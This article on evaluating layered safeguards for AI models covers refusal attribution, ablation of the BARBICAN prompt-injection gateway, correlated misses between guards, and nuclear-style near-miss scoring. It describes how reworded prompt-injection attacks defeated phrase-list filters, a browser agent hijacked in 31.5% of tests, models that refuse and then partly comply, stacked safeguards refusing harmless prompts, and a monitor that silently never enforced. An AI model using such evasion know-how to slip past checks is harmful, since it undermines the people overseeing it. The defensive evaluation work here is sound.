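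The lack of a provider filter, which Hossain and colleagues emphasize, seems to explain only part of the rise in their counts. Azure's filter stopped 6 of the 30 direct attacks on GPT-5. Even if all 6 had succeeded, the total would have been 16, well below 23 or 24. The change of model probably explains much of the rest, though with so few runs, some of it could be chance.

Small samples limit most of the study's comparisons. Each combination of model and attack had 30 runs, so a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 18 points either way. The tool was also simulated, and the researchers had a stake in the result because they were proposing their own filters as the remedy. The filters compare text with a list of 20 attack phrases, three of which contain the marker used in the test attacks. That could have made the filters look better than they are, so the researchers replaced the marker with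 random text. The filters still blocked 90 of 90 attacks with Qwen and 88 of 90 with Llama.

Rewording the attacks defeated the filters. With the filters on, reworded attacks succeeded in 20 of 30 runs on GPT-5, 18 on Qwen and 17 on Llama, almost the same as with no filters. Developers can inspect and repair a safeguard they control, but controlling it doesn't make it effective.

The safeguard still depends partly on the model. The researchers' filters always give the same verdict on the same text, but the model influences which text reaches them. The filters blocked all 30 runs of one slow-building memory attack with Qwen and with Llama, but none with GPT-5. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes its own defense, similarly reports that some rival defenses did well on Gemini 2.5 but much worse on Llama 3.3 70B.

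### Does the source matter if the output is safe?

Attribution identifies the component that refused a request, but doesn't establish that the system is safe. When Zhang and colleagues sent InternVL3-8B one kind of disguised request, WildGuard blocked 28 and the model refused 34, so the guard accounted for 45% of the refusals. But 13 of the model's 34 refusals also contained harmful material, because the model declined and then partly complied. Another 35 answers were harmful with no refusal. Overall, 48% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 57% without the guard. The guard blocked 28 requests, but there were only 9 fewer harmful answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the blocked requests would probably have failed anyway. To measure what a guard prevents, evaluators have to remove or replace it and run the attacks again. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) compares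 how 19 layered defenses have handled that problem.

There is a good case for ignoring attribution. A customer whose address stays private doesn't benefit from knowing which component protected it. Developers use several safeguards so that one can cover for another. InternVL3-8B's 91 refusals behind a blind guard were still real refusals. If either of two components would have stopped a request, crediting one of them is partly arbitrary. A developer worried about future changes can rerun the whole test after each one and see whether more attacks succeed.

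Rerunning the test works only if the developer knows that something has changed and the test includes the attacks that the system is no longer protected against. A provider can adjust its filter even when the developer changes nothing. The team that left Azure would have missed the main problem if it had retested with only the tool and memory attacks.

New versions of a model can also refuse less reliably than old ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found a decline in how the previous version handled self-harm risks, and noted comparable declines reported in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. An application that relied on the older model's refusals could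 therefore become less safe after an upgrade, even if the new model is better in almost every other way.

Anthropic's own chat service, claude.ai, has some protection against this. It gives the model a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions, and the safety instructions in it improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. Anthropic had also changed that prompt to deal with most of the weaknesses it found in Mythos 5, while it worked on fixing them in training. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the developer interface without a system prompt. Because the prompt belongs to the chat service, a shop that tried the model there and then built its assistant on the developer interface would not automatically get the same protection.

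The gap can be much wider for agents. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*, attackers hijacked a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of tests without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A developer who knew only the lower figure could easily credit the model for it and expect the same rate in a product without those safeguards.

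Developers may remove a protection through a change that doesn't look like a safety decision. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) ran automated attacks on four small artificial applications. A limit on how much text an application could process was enough to eliminate every finding of leaked sensitive information, because the attacks took several steps and the limit cut them off. Developers usually set such limits to control costs, so one who raised the limit to allow longer conversations could bring the leaks back.

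Attribution lets a developer look for such losses before making a change. A team planning to leave Azure could see from its traces that the provider's filter had stopped all 30 memory attacks of one kind. It could then run those 30 attacks against the new model before any customer used it.

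## How much does each safeguard contribute to the result?

A component trace shows which safeguard stopped a request, but not what would have happened without that safeguard. The system ran once, with every safeguard in place, and a later one might have stopped the same request.

Suppose the shop puts two guards in front of its assistant and tests them with 100 attacks. Guard A blocks 80. Guard B receives only the other 20 and blocks 5 of them. Anyone reading the trace would credit A with 80 blocks and B with 5. But B would also have blocked the 80 attacks that A blocked if it had received them.

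| Guards switched on | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| A and B | 85 |
| B only | 85 |
| A only | 80 |
| Neither | 0 |

A safeguard's *counterfactual contribution* is the difference between the result with it and the result without it. Guard A contributes nothing when B is on and 80 blocks when B is off. The guard share doesn't measure this, because it only divides up the refusals that occurred. Removing one guard at a time can also mislead. The shop would find that removing A loses 0 blocks and removing B loses 5, but removing both would lose 85.

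Philosophers call this situation, where one cause acts before a backup that would have had the same effect, preemption. David Lewis radically revised his theory of causation because of doubts about how it handled preemption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. Nuclear engineers have the same problem when they rank a plant's equipment by importance. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned the US nuclear regulator that a group of components can matter for risk even if no single member does.

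Testing every combination of safeguards shows how much each one's contribution depends on the others. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tests all eight combinations of three safeguards on a system that answers questions about UK building rules from a library of documents. The attacks planted false documents in the library. A filter that admits only registered documents, running alone, raised the share of correct answers to the attacked questions by 44 points, from 42% to 86%. With the other two safeguards on, it raised the share by only 10 points, from 7% to 17%, because one of them, which checks answers against their cited evidence, made the system refuse most questions. Ten safeguards would have 1,024 combinations, so few developers can test them all.

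The same safeguard can make one model less vulnerable to attack and another more vulnerable. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI operators in simulated control rooms, reports that one set of guardrails lowered attack success by up to 16.7 points with GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 9.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Counting how often a safeguard fires can't replace these tests. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examined five rule-based gates on an agent that changes airline bookings. One gate fired 90 times, 70 of them correctly, yet the agent completed no fewer tasks without it. Only removing the cancellation gate lowered task success. The test measured completed tasks, not harm, so the other gates may still have made the agent safer.

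### Four experiments under one name

An *ablation* disables part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* found that evaluations of 16 of 19 layered defenses measured contributions by removing or isolating components. Only one stated clearly what happened to the inputs that the removed component would have judged. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) removes one gate at a time from a defense for agents' shared memory, and it at least presents its figures as conditional on the gates that remain.

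*Deletion Is Not Substitution* compares four kinds of ablation on BARBICAN, a gateway from the same research group that checks text passing between a model and its tools for hidden instructions. Rules and a similarity score settle the clear cases. Borderline inputs go to an *arbitrator*, a small neural classifier that labels each one an attack or harmless. The gateway is *fail-closed*, meaning it blocks any input that remains unresolved.

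| Operation | What the evaluator changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Switches the arbitrator off | The other components, but not necessarily the rules for handling borderline inputs |
| Substitution | Overwrites every verdict with the same one, such as "harmless" | The choice of inputs to refer, the thresholds and the rules for acting on a verdict |
| Repair | Corrects a fault in the arbitrator | Everything else |
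| Transplant | Puts a different, separately tested classifier in its place | Everything else |

Substitution isolates the effect of the arbitrator's verdicts. Repair and transplant test whether better verdicts would improve the system. Deletion mixes the arbitrator's effect with the effect of the surrounding rules, and the evaluator also has to decide how to route borderline inputs without the arbitrator.

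### What BARBICAN's arbitrator contributed

The test set had 12,500 attacks and 12,500 harmless prompts. With everything running, BARBICAN blocked 10,084 of the attacks and 520 of the harmless prompts. The researchers then removed the arbitrator in three ways.

| What happens to borderline inputs with the arbitrator off | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| They leave review and go on to later checks | 674 |
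| They stay in review, and the gateway blocks those that no rule releases | 135 |
| The gateway's own fallback treats them as attacks | 12 |

All three could appear in a results table as "without arbitrator", though the largest is 56 times the smallest.

Substitution gave a much narrower range. Fixing every verdict at "attack" changed 12 decisions, all for the better, and fixing every verdict at "harmless" changed 140, all for the worse. The arbitrator could therefore affect the outcome for only these 152 inputs, all of which were attacks. A single line of code that always returns "attack" would match a perfect arbitrator on them.

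The arbitrator had little influence because of how the gateway handled its verdicts. BARBICAN sent the arbitrator 7,453 inputs, about 97% of them attacks.

| Arbitrator's verdict | Inputs | What the gateway did |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, with high confidence | 4,611 | Blocked them on the verdict |
| Attack, with low confidence | 1,500 | Blocked them by default |
| Harmless | 1,330 | Blocked them by default |
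| Harmless | 12 | Released them |

The default accounts for 2,830 of these blocks. When the researchers fixed every verdict at "harmless", the gateway still blocked 7,301 of the 7,453 inputs, so at most 140 of the other 4,611 blocks depended on the arbitrator's verdict. An evaluator who read the trace would probably credit the arbitrator with all 4,611, since a confident verdict came before each one.

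The 674 came mostly from a change to the default. Deletion done this way took all 7,453 inputs out of review, so the rule that blocks unresolved reviews no longer applied to them. A later check blocked 6,767 of them, and the other 686 got through. The full system had also released 12 of those 686, which leaves 674 additional releases.

#### A limit on any classifier in that position

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Of the inputs that a component receives, count only those that the system would release if the component called them harmless. Suppose *h* of these really are harmless and *m* are attacks. A component that always answers "attack" gets *m* of them right, one that always answers "harmless" gets *h* right, and a perfect one gets *h* + *m* right. The most that any classifier can gain over the better of the two fixed answers is therefore

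*min*(*h*, *m*).

For BARBICAN, *h* is 0 and *m* is 152, so the limit is zero. The limit holds only if the component's verdict on one input doesn't affect how the system handles other inputs, and if the release rules depend only on whether the verdict is "attack" or "harmless", not on the component's confidence.

#### Better classifiers in the same place

The arbitrator was also faulty. A wrong setting in its tokenizer, the software that splits text into units for the model, turned a 29-unit input into 51 units, with markers for unknown text between the words. The arbitrator scored 0.39 at separating attacks from harmless inputs, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Correcting the setting raised its score to 0.86, but the gateway then blocked 41 fewer attacks. The repaired arbitrator labeled inputs harmless about twice as often, and 93% of those labels were wrong because nearly everything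 it received was an attack.

The researchers next replaced the arbitrator with Prompt Guard 2, a much stronger public classifier, but only 16 decisions changed. Prompt Guard 2 correctly classified 202 harmless inputs, but the gateway blocked them all. When the researchers used the same classifier for the earlier similarity score instead, 1,015 decisions changed, and the gateway caught more attacks and blocked fewer harmless prompts. In that position, the classifier helped determine which inputs were borderline.

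If BARBICAN had released every input that Prompt Guard 2 cleared, it would have avoided 202 false alarms but relied on later checks to catch 1,596 attacks that Prompt Guard 2 also labeled harmless. BARBICAN's strict rule makes sense if a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, although it gives the arbitrator almost no influence on the result.

Whether to improve a component and whether to keep it are separate questions. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) gave nuclear engineers a measure for each. *Risk reduction worth* helps them choose which features to improve, and *risk achievement worth* helps them choose which most need maintenance to keep risk at its present level. A perfect arbitrator in BARBICAN would stop 12 more attacks on this test set. Losing the arbitrator would let 673 more attacks through if borderline inputs went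 on to the later checks, but none if the fallback treated those inputs as attacks.

### Components missing from the design documents

An evaluator can't test a component without knowing it exists. BARBICAN's documents describe four stages, but the researchers found ten differences between the documented design and the traces. An undocumented memory of 118 known attack patterns blocked 2,132 inputs outright. Another undocumented step could block a request after the earlier stages had allowed it. One stage used fixed thresholds, although the documents said it adapted them to recent traffic.

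The documents also omitted five handwritten rules for sending inputs to review. Without these rules, the gateway missed 937 more attacks, a far larger effect than the arbitrator's verdicts could have. The developers had written the rules for patterns in the output of their own prompt generator, which also produced 20,519 of the 25,000 test prompts, so the rules might contribute much less against other attacks. On a separate set of prompts from outside collections, BARBICAN caught 31% of attacks, while Prompt Guard 2 alone caught 78% with a slightly lower false-positive rate.

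The same two researchers, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, had found similar problems in CASCADE, their earlier gateway, when they checked its records for 5,000 requests in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026). They had compared the full system with a set of rules running alone, and the full system caught 1,173 more attacks. Nobody could tell how much of that gain came from the later stages, because the full system also contained a different set of rules, which flagged 3,707 requests while the standalone set flagged 2,216.

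CASCADE also used a language model to review about a third of the requests, which took roughly 2.5 seconds each. The model didn't change which requests the system flagged, because the rules accepted none of its 90 "not malicious" verdicts. But it turned 1,492 referrals to a human into automatic denials, which cut the human queue from 68.5% of requests to 38.6%. Of those new denials, 49 were of harmless requests.

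### A check for verdicts that cannot reach the output

A component can lose its influence even if nobody changes it. In an earlier version of BARBICAN, the memory of known attacks contained entries from the test set, and a "harmless" verdict from the arbitrator could release 3,309 harmless inputs. After the developers cleaned the memory, such a verdict could release none. The change improved the gateway, whose false-positive rate fell to 4%, but it also made the arbitrator's verdicts almost irrelevant.

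Missing connections in the software can have the same effect. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a team that was preparing to switch a monitor on a live agent system from observing to enforcing when it discovered that the setting never reached the running program. After the switch, the monitor would have kept observing while everyone believed it was enforcing.

*Deletion Is Not Substitution* proposes an automated check that developers can run whenever they change the code. It adapts a method from software testing, in which engineers deliberately break a program to see whether their tests detect the fault.

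1. Run the system normally on a labeled test set.
2. Run it again with every verdict from the component fixed at "harmless". The inputs that the system now releases are the only ones that the component can affect.
3. Work out the results for a fixed verdict of "attack" by blocking every input that the component received. This needs no third run.
4. Raise a flag unless the real component does significantly better than both fixed verdicts.
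5. If the component can release at least 25 harmless inputs, compare it with random verdicts as well, and raise a flag if it does no better than chance.

A flag stops the new code's release unless the developer has declared the component redundant. A developer might declare the shop's Guard A redundant because it adds nothing until Guard B fails.

The researchers tried the check on a simulated system built from public classifiers, in 42 configurations not used for tuning. They introduced four faults and compared the check with two common alternatives: testing whether the whole system's results had worsened, and monitoring how well the classifier separated attacks from harmless inputs.

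| Fault | Substitution check | Whole-system test | Classifier monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's scores reversed | 31 of 42 | 31 | 36 |
| Classifier's scores mostly random | 29 | 32 | 36 |
| No "harmless" verdict can release anything | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| Classifier's threshold set too low | 8 | 15 | 0 |

Only the substitution check found the blocked verdicts every time. The classifier monitor could not detect them because the classifier still worked. The monitor was better than the substitution check at finding faults in the classifier itself, so a developer needs both.

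### Does the result apply beyond BARBICAN?

The BARBICAN evidence comes from one gateway, measured by members of the group that built it. They chose which experiments to run, although they reported all of them and released the traces. They tested whether the gateway classified prompts correctly, not whether an agent using it caused harm.

The simulation of public classifiers shows that an arbitrator can contribute a lot. In its standard configuration, about half of the 3,541 borderline inputs were attacks, and a "harmless" verdict could release 1,231 harmless inputs and 778 attacks. An arbitrator could therefore gain at most 778 decisions over the better fixed answer, and Llama Guard 3 gained 519. Deletion and substitution gave results of similar size. When the researchers changed which inputs counted as borderline, so that at least 97% of them were attacks, no classifier could have gained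 more than 80 decisions in 3,000. This supports their explanation that the arbitrator's position limits its contribution, but a simulation built from stored scores is weaker evidence than a test of another deployed system.

The researchers found one example in another team's code. SafeHarness, a defense for AI agents, sends an input to a language model only if a text pattern has already matched, and flags the input if either the pattern or the model detects an attack. The model can't change the flag, because the pattern has already raised it. The model may still contribute, because it also rewrites the text that the agent receives. The researchers read this code but did not test the whole defense.

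### What to record

Evaluators can run these experiments only if the developer has kept the right records. For each request, the trace should include what every component received, its score and verdict, the thresholds in force and the rule behind the final action. Evaluators need that rule to tell whether a request was blocked on the arbitrator's verdict or by default. CASCADE's records omitted the thresholds and the combined score used for its decisions. The released code contained four possible values for the review threshold, and the researchers identified the right one only because many scores fell on two values that revealed it.

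Evaluators also need to know the order of the requests and the state of the system when each run began. CASCADE used different thresholds while it warmed up, so it denied 12 attacks early in the run but referred identical copies to a human later. With BARBICAN, the researchers restored the same saved state before every run. They also confirmed that the system reproduced its earlier results before they changed anything. Without that check, they could not have attributed a difference of 12 decisions to the arbitrator.

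The developer should build in a way to hold any component's verdict at a chosen value. Anyone who publishes an ablation should state how they switched the component off, what share of its inputs were attacks, and how many attacks and how many other inputs its verdict could release.

The shop could measure the overlap between its two guards more easily by sending a copy of every request that Guard A blocks to Guard B in detect mode. The trace would then show that B also flags the 80 attacks credited to A, and no attack would have to reach the model. This works because both guards read the same message. If a safeguard rewrites the message or changes which component handles it next, the shop has to run the attacks again.

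## Can tests of separate safeguards predict how the whole system fails?

Developers often have a test result for each safeguard but none for the combination. They can multiply the separate miss rates to get the combined rate only if the guards' misses are unrelated. In that case, if two guards each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both. If both guards miss exactly the same attacks, the second guard doesn't help and 10% still get through.

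For two safeguards that judge the same inputs, the general rule is

*joint miss rate* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of attacks that each safeguard misses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The rule is exact because it only rearranges the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no outcomes. When both rates are 0.1, the square root is 0.09.

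| Correlation between the misses | Attacks that get past both guards |
|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second guard still cuts misses from 10% to 5.5%, so it may well be worth having. But a developer who multiplied the two guards' miss rates would expect only 1% of attacks to get through.

### Why safeguards miss the same attacks

Two safeguards can miss the same attacks even if they share no code or training data, because some attacks are harder to recognize than others. Suppose that 80 of 100 attacks are easy and both safeguards catch all of them. The other 20 are hard, and each safeguard has a 50% chance of catching each one, independently of the other safeguard. Each safeguard then misses about 10 of the 100 attacks. Multiplying the two 10% miss rates predicts that one attack will get past both, but about 5 will, a quarter of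 the hard ones.

Reliability engineers studied this problem in software long before language models had safeguards. They hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently, so that one could back up another. In experiments, the versions' failures were strongly correlated, although systems with several versions were still much more reliable on average than single versions. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) applied the mathematics from this research to programs that detect intruders on a computer network, and wrote that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct".

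The correlation can also be negative, which is safer than if the guards failed independently. Suppose that half of all attacks arrive in users' messages and half in tool results. Guard A misses 20% of the first kind and none of the second, while Guard B does the reverse. Each guard misses 10% overall, but no attack gets past both. The two detectors with the best average scores may not be the best pair, so Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately on each type of attack.

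In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured joint misses for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The test set had 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which a safeguard should have blocked. One safeguard was a list of 174 text-matching rules. The others were language models that judged each action.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
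|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| The rules and one model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The figures for the two judges imply a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing judges from different companies brought no clear advantage. The combined miss rate for the rules and the judge was close to the product of their separate miss rates, probably because matching text patterns is very different from reading an action for its meaning. However, only 7 actions got past both, and the rules did not pass a stricter statistical test of independence with any of the judges.

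An independent safeguard can still be weak. The rules missed 53% of actions from areas they did not cover, such as cloud identity settings. Yang then added a pack of cloud rules, which reduced the rule list's misses by a fifth but caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed.

A safeguard's score when tested separately can also depend on parts of the system outside the test. One judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if those referrals count as caught, as they do in the table above, and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure applies only if a human reviews the referred actions and stops them.

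### Same behavior, same input, same system

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven safeguards on two small models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b. Both are weak by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to a system built today. The paper's distinction between three measurements doesn't depend on the model.

| What the evaluator compares | Question it answers |
|---|---|
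| The same harmful behavior, with a separate attack designed for each safeguard | Can an attacker get this kind of harm past each safeguard? |
| The same input, sent to both safeguards | Do both safeguards miss this input? |
| The assembled system, attacked as a whole | How often does harm get through in practice? |

The equation for the joint miss rate applies only to safeguards that receive the same input. Attacking each safeguard separately can show that they share a kind of failure, but not that the same input gets past both. Two guards might both fail to protect customers' addresses, but against different messages, each of which the other guard would have caught. Neither the joint miss rate nor the separate attacks determine how the assembled system will perform, because one safeguard can change what the next one receives.

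#### Correlation with no safeguard present

The researchers first attacked each of the seven safeguards separately on Vicuna and compared which of 100 harmful behaviors they could obtain. For the 15 of 21 pairs that didn't include the strongest safeguard, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, which looks like good evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

They then ran the same attack several times on the model with no safeguards. The results of two runs had an average correlation of 0.620, because the model gives in to some harmful requests more easily than others. Five pairs of safeguards exceeded that baseline, by at most 0.026, but the baseline varied by 0.094 between pairs of runs. The researchers therefore could not distinguish any pair's correlation from that of two attacks on the unprotected model. The safeguards were far from independent, but most of their correlation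 came from the difficulty of the requests. Adjusting for that difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation among the 15 pairs.

When the researchers sent the same 800 inputs to every safeguard, the results for two safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1. Neither had blocked anything, so the researchers were grading the unprotected model's answers both times. An evaluator with component traces could see this from the two block counts of zero. A high block count can also be misleading. On Llama-2, WildGuard blocked 514 of the 800 inputs, but almost all of those attacks would have failed anyway.

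#### The assembled system

The strongest guard stopped nearly everything in the main tests, so the researchers also combined the other six safeguards. Tested alone on Vicuna, each of the six let between 65% and 75% of attacks succeed. Multiplying the six rates gives 14%, which is far too low, partly because each test included the same model, so the multiplication counts the model's own refusals six times.

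A more careful estimate counts the harmful behaviors the attacker obtained in all six separate tests, which came to 47%. When the researchers attacked the assembled system, 57% of attacks succeeded. The best single safeguard had allowed 65%, so combining the safeguards achieved less than half of the predicted improvement. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

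The separate tests underestimated false refusals too. When tested alone, at least one of the seven safeguards caused a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless prompts, but the assembled system refused 83. No single safeguard had caused a refusal on any of the additional 23, so no calculation from the separate results could have identified them. Two of the safeguards alter how the model produces its answer, and together they triggered refusals that neither triggered alone. The harmless prompts were counterparts of harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

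### A thousand attacks and no harm

Testing the assembled system avoids these errors, but a good system may produce no harm during the whole test. The evaluator can then only put an upper limit on the harm rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* attempts in a row all end harmlessly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*.

After 1,000 attempts without harm, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million with the same confidence would take about 3 million such attempts.

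The rule assumes that each attempt is an independent random draw from the attacks the system will face. A thousand rewordings of one attack provide much less evidence than a thousand different attacks. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives cautious limits that account for an assessor's doubts about this assumption.

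Component traces can reveal a difference between two systems that both prevented harm in every test. A *near miss* is a harmful attempt that passes one or more safeguards before a later one stops it. Suppose two systems each face 1,000 attacks and no attack causes harm, but more attacks reach the last safeguard in System B than in System A. Earlier tests suggest that the last safeguard misses 1% of the attacks it receives.

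| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that reached the last safeguard | 10 | 100 |
| Expected number of harmful outputs | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of seeing no harm at all | 90% | 37% |

On these figures, System B is ten times as dangerous, but a clean result would not be surprising for either system. If both results are clean, final outputs alone give both systems the same limit of 0.3%.

The comparison assumes that the 1% miss rate from the earlier tests also applies to the attacks that reach the last safeguard. It may not, because those attacks have already got past the other safeguards and are likely to be harder to stop. If the last safeguard misses 10% of them, the expected harms rise to 1 for System A and 10 for System B. System A would still have a 35% chance of a clean result, but System B's chance would be less than 1 in 30,000. A clean result would therefore let the evaluator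 practically rule out a 10% miss rate for System B, but not for System A.

Without an outside estimate like that 1%, the trace does little to lower the upper limit on the system's failure rate. System B's last safeguard stopped all 100 attacks that reached it, so the evaluator can put its miss rate below about 3%. Only one attack in ten reached that safeguard, so the limit for the whole system is about 0.3%, the same as the limit from the final outputs alone. To lower it, the evaluator needs other evidence about the last safeguard, such as a larger test on similar attacks.

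#### When component failures are good news

*Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) studies the same question for systems that shut down a nuclear plant in an emergency. Its example has two channels, and the system fails only if both fail on the same demand. The paper uses Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor states how likely each failure rate seems before testing, then updates those beliefs with the results. With one mathematically convenient family of starting beliefs, records of the separate channels made no difference to the estimate for the whole system.

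With other starting beliefs, the records did matter. In one example, the assessor knows from long experience that one channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the other on 1 in 2,000, but not how often both fail on the same demand. The system then handles 10,000 demands without failing.

| What the assessor knows | Middle estimate of system failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet, before the test | 250 |
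| The system never failed | 70 |
| The channels failed 10 times and 5 times, but never together | 50 |
| Neither channel failed at all | 420 |

Fifteen component failures were more reassuring than none, because the channels had 15 opportunities to fail together and never did. A test in which neither channel fails gives no such direct evidence about the overlap, and it even raises the estimate above its starting value. This is because channels that tend to fail on the same demands fail on fewer demands overall, which makes a test with no failures more likely. In practice, an assessor who expected about 15 failures and saw none should also ask whether the test was realistic.

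In the example of Systems A and B, by contrast, more near misses indicated more danger because they showed how often the system depended on its last safeguard. In the nuclear example, the assessor already knew how often each channel failed, so the records could only add information about whether the failures coincided. An evaluator can't interpret a count of near misses without knowing which situation applies.

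### How the US nuclear regulator scores near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a program that estimates how close each reported event at a nuclear plant came to damaging the reactor's core. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up the program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. A year earlier, a review committee had recommended that the agency analyze *precursors*, events that could have led to a serious accident but didn't.

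The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the method:

1. Reviewers read the event reports that plants must file and discard the roughly 85% that don't meet the criteria for a closer look.
2. For a detailed analysis, an analyst takes a computer model of risk at that particular plant and marks the equipment that broke as failed.
3. The rest of the equipment keeps its usual probabilities of failure.
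4. The analyst calculates the probability that the event would have ended in core damage. If equipment broke but nothing set off an emergency, the analyst calculates how much the breakdown raised that probability while it lasted.

The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if it estimates that the probability of core damage was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. In 1985, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its main supply of water to the steam generators, and operators then cut off the emergency supply by mistake. A relief valve also failed to close properly. The operators recovered and the core was undamaged, but the NRC put the probability of core damage at about one in a hundred.

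These scores prevent the common mistake of counting all near misses as equally serious. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 9 precursors that analysts found among the 165 reports plants filed in 2024, and a tenth found through an inspection. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk, but a simple count would have given them less than 3% of the weight.

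The shop could score attacks on its assistant in the same way, by estimating the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. An attack that the input classifier blocks scores close to zero if the model, the tool gate and the output classifier would probably have stopped it too. An attack that reaches the last safeguard scores 1% if that safeguard misses one in 100. Adding up the scores gives the expected number of harms, which was 0.1 for System A's ten near misses.

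The NRC also looks for danger that nobody noticed at the time. If a backup pump fails a routine test, analysts work out how long it had been broken and whether other equipment was out of service during the same period. In one of the agency's examples, a reactor shuts down without trouble, but a backup cooling system fails a test 20 days later. The system would not have worked if operators had needed it during the shutdown. A company that learns its output classifier was off for three weeks could search its traces for attacks that would have reached the classifier in that time. The search is complete only if the company kept every trace, not just a sample.

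Plants don't normally have to report the failure of one part when others can do the same job, so the regulator can miss some overlapping failures. AI developers could have the same gap if they record only harmful outputs and blocked requests, because a classifier that silently stopped working would not appear in either record.

The method also needs a good model of risk. The shop would have to know how often its last safeguard misses attacks that have already passed the others, which a vendor's average score doesn't show. The National Academy of Engineering describes the nuclear program's main purpose as measuring risk across all operating plants, not at individual ones.

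### Attackers adapt and models change

Unlike a storm that hits a plant's generators, an attacker searches for a system's weakest safeguard. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then often repeat whatever worked. Littlewood and Strigini point out that intruders may exploit a security hole intensively from its discovery until somebody fixes it. An estimate of 0.1 harms per 1,000 attacks could therefore be accurate until the first success but far too low within an hour of it.

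Littlewood and Strigini argue, against some security engineers, that probabilities are useful even for deliberate attacks, because the system's owner doesn't know when the next new attack will come or whether it will work. They suggest measuring the time until the first successful intrusion separately from what follows. For the shop, the number of near misses may help estimate how soon the first success will come. It doesn't help much in estimating the damage afterward, which depends on how quickly the shop notices and repairs the fault.

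Miss rates depend on the attacker. The strongest guard in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* let 3% of attacks succeed with one method and 19% with another, even though the second method tried only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. Yang used a fixed list of actions that nobody had adapted to the safeguards. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, so the low joint miss rate for the rules and a judge may rise under a determined attack.

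AI systems also change faster than nuclear plants. A plant may run the same pump for decades, but an AI developer can replace the model behind a safeguard in an afternoon. Because a safeguard's effect can depend on the model, the correlations, miss rates and 1,000 harmless attempts recorded on the old system may not apply to the new one.

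## Which model and which safeguards was the evaluator testing?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which immediately topped several rankings. Some of the answers counted in its scores came from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, and added classifiers to Fable 5 so it could release that version to everyone. The classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for *distillation*, which means training another model on Claude's output. "Claude Fable 5" therefore refers to the model together with its classifiers, and its score depends on what happened to the requests they flagged.

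### What happened to a flagged request

Each interface handled flagged requests differently. According to Anthropic's system card, the web, desktop and mobile apps sent a flagged request to Opus 4.8 and told the user which model had received it. The developer interface (API) blocked the request by default and returned a refusal with a category such as "cyber", but developers could turn on fallback. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, switched to Opus 4.8 automatically but recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. A tester who saved only the answers couldn't tell which model had written them.

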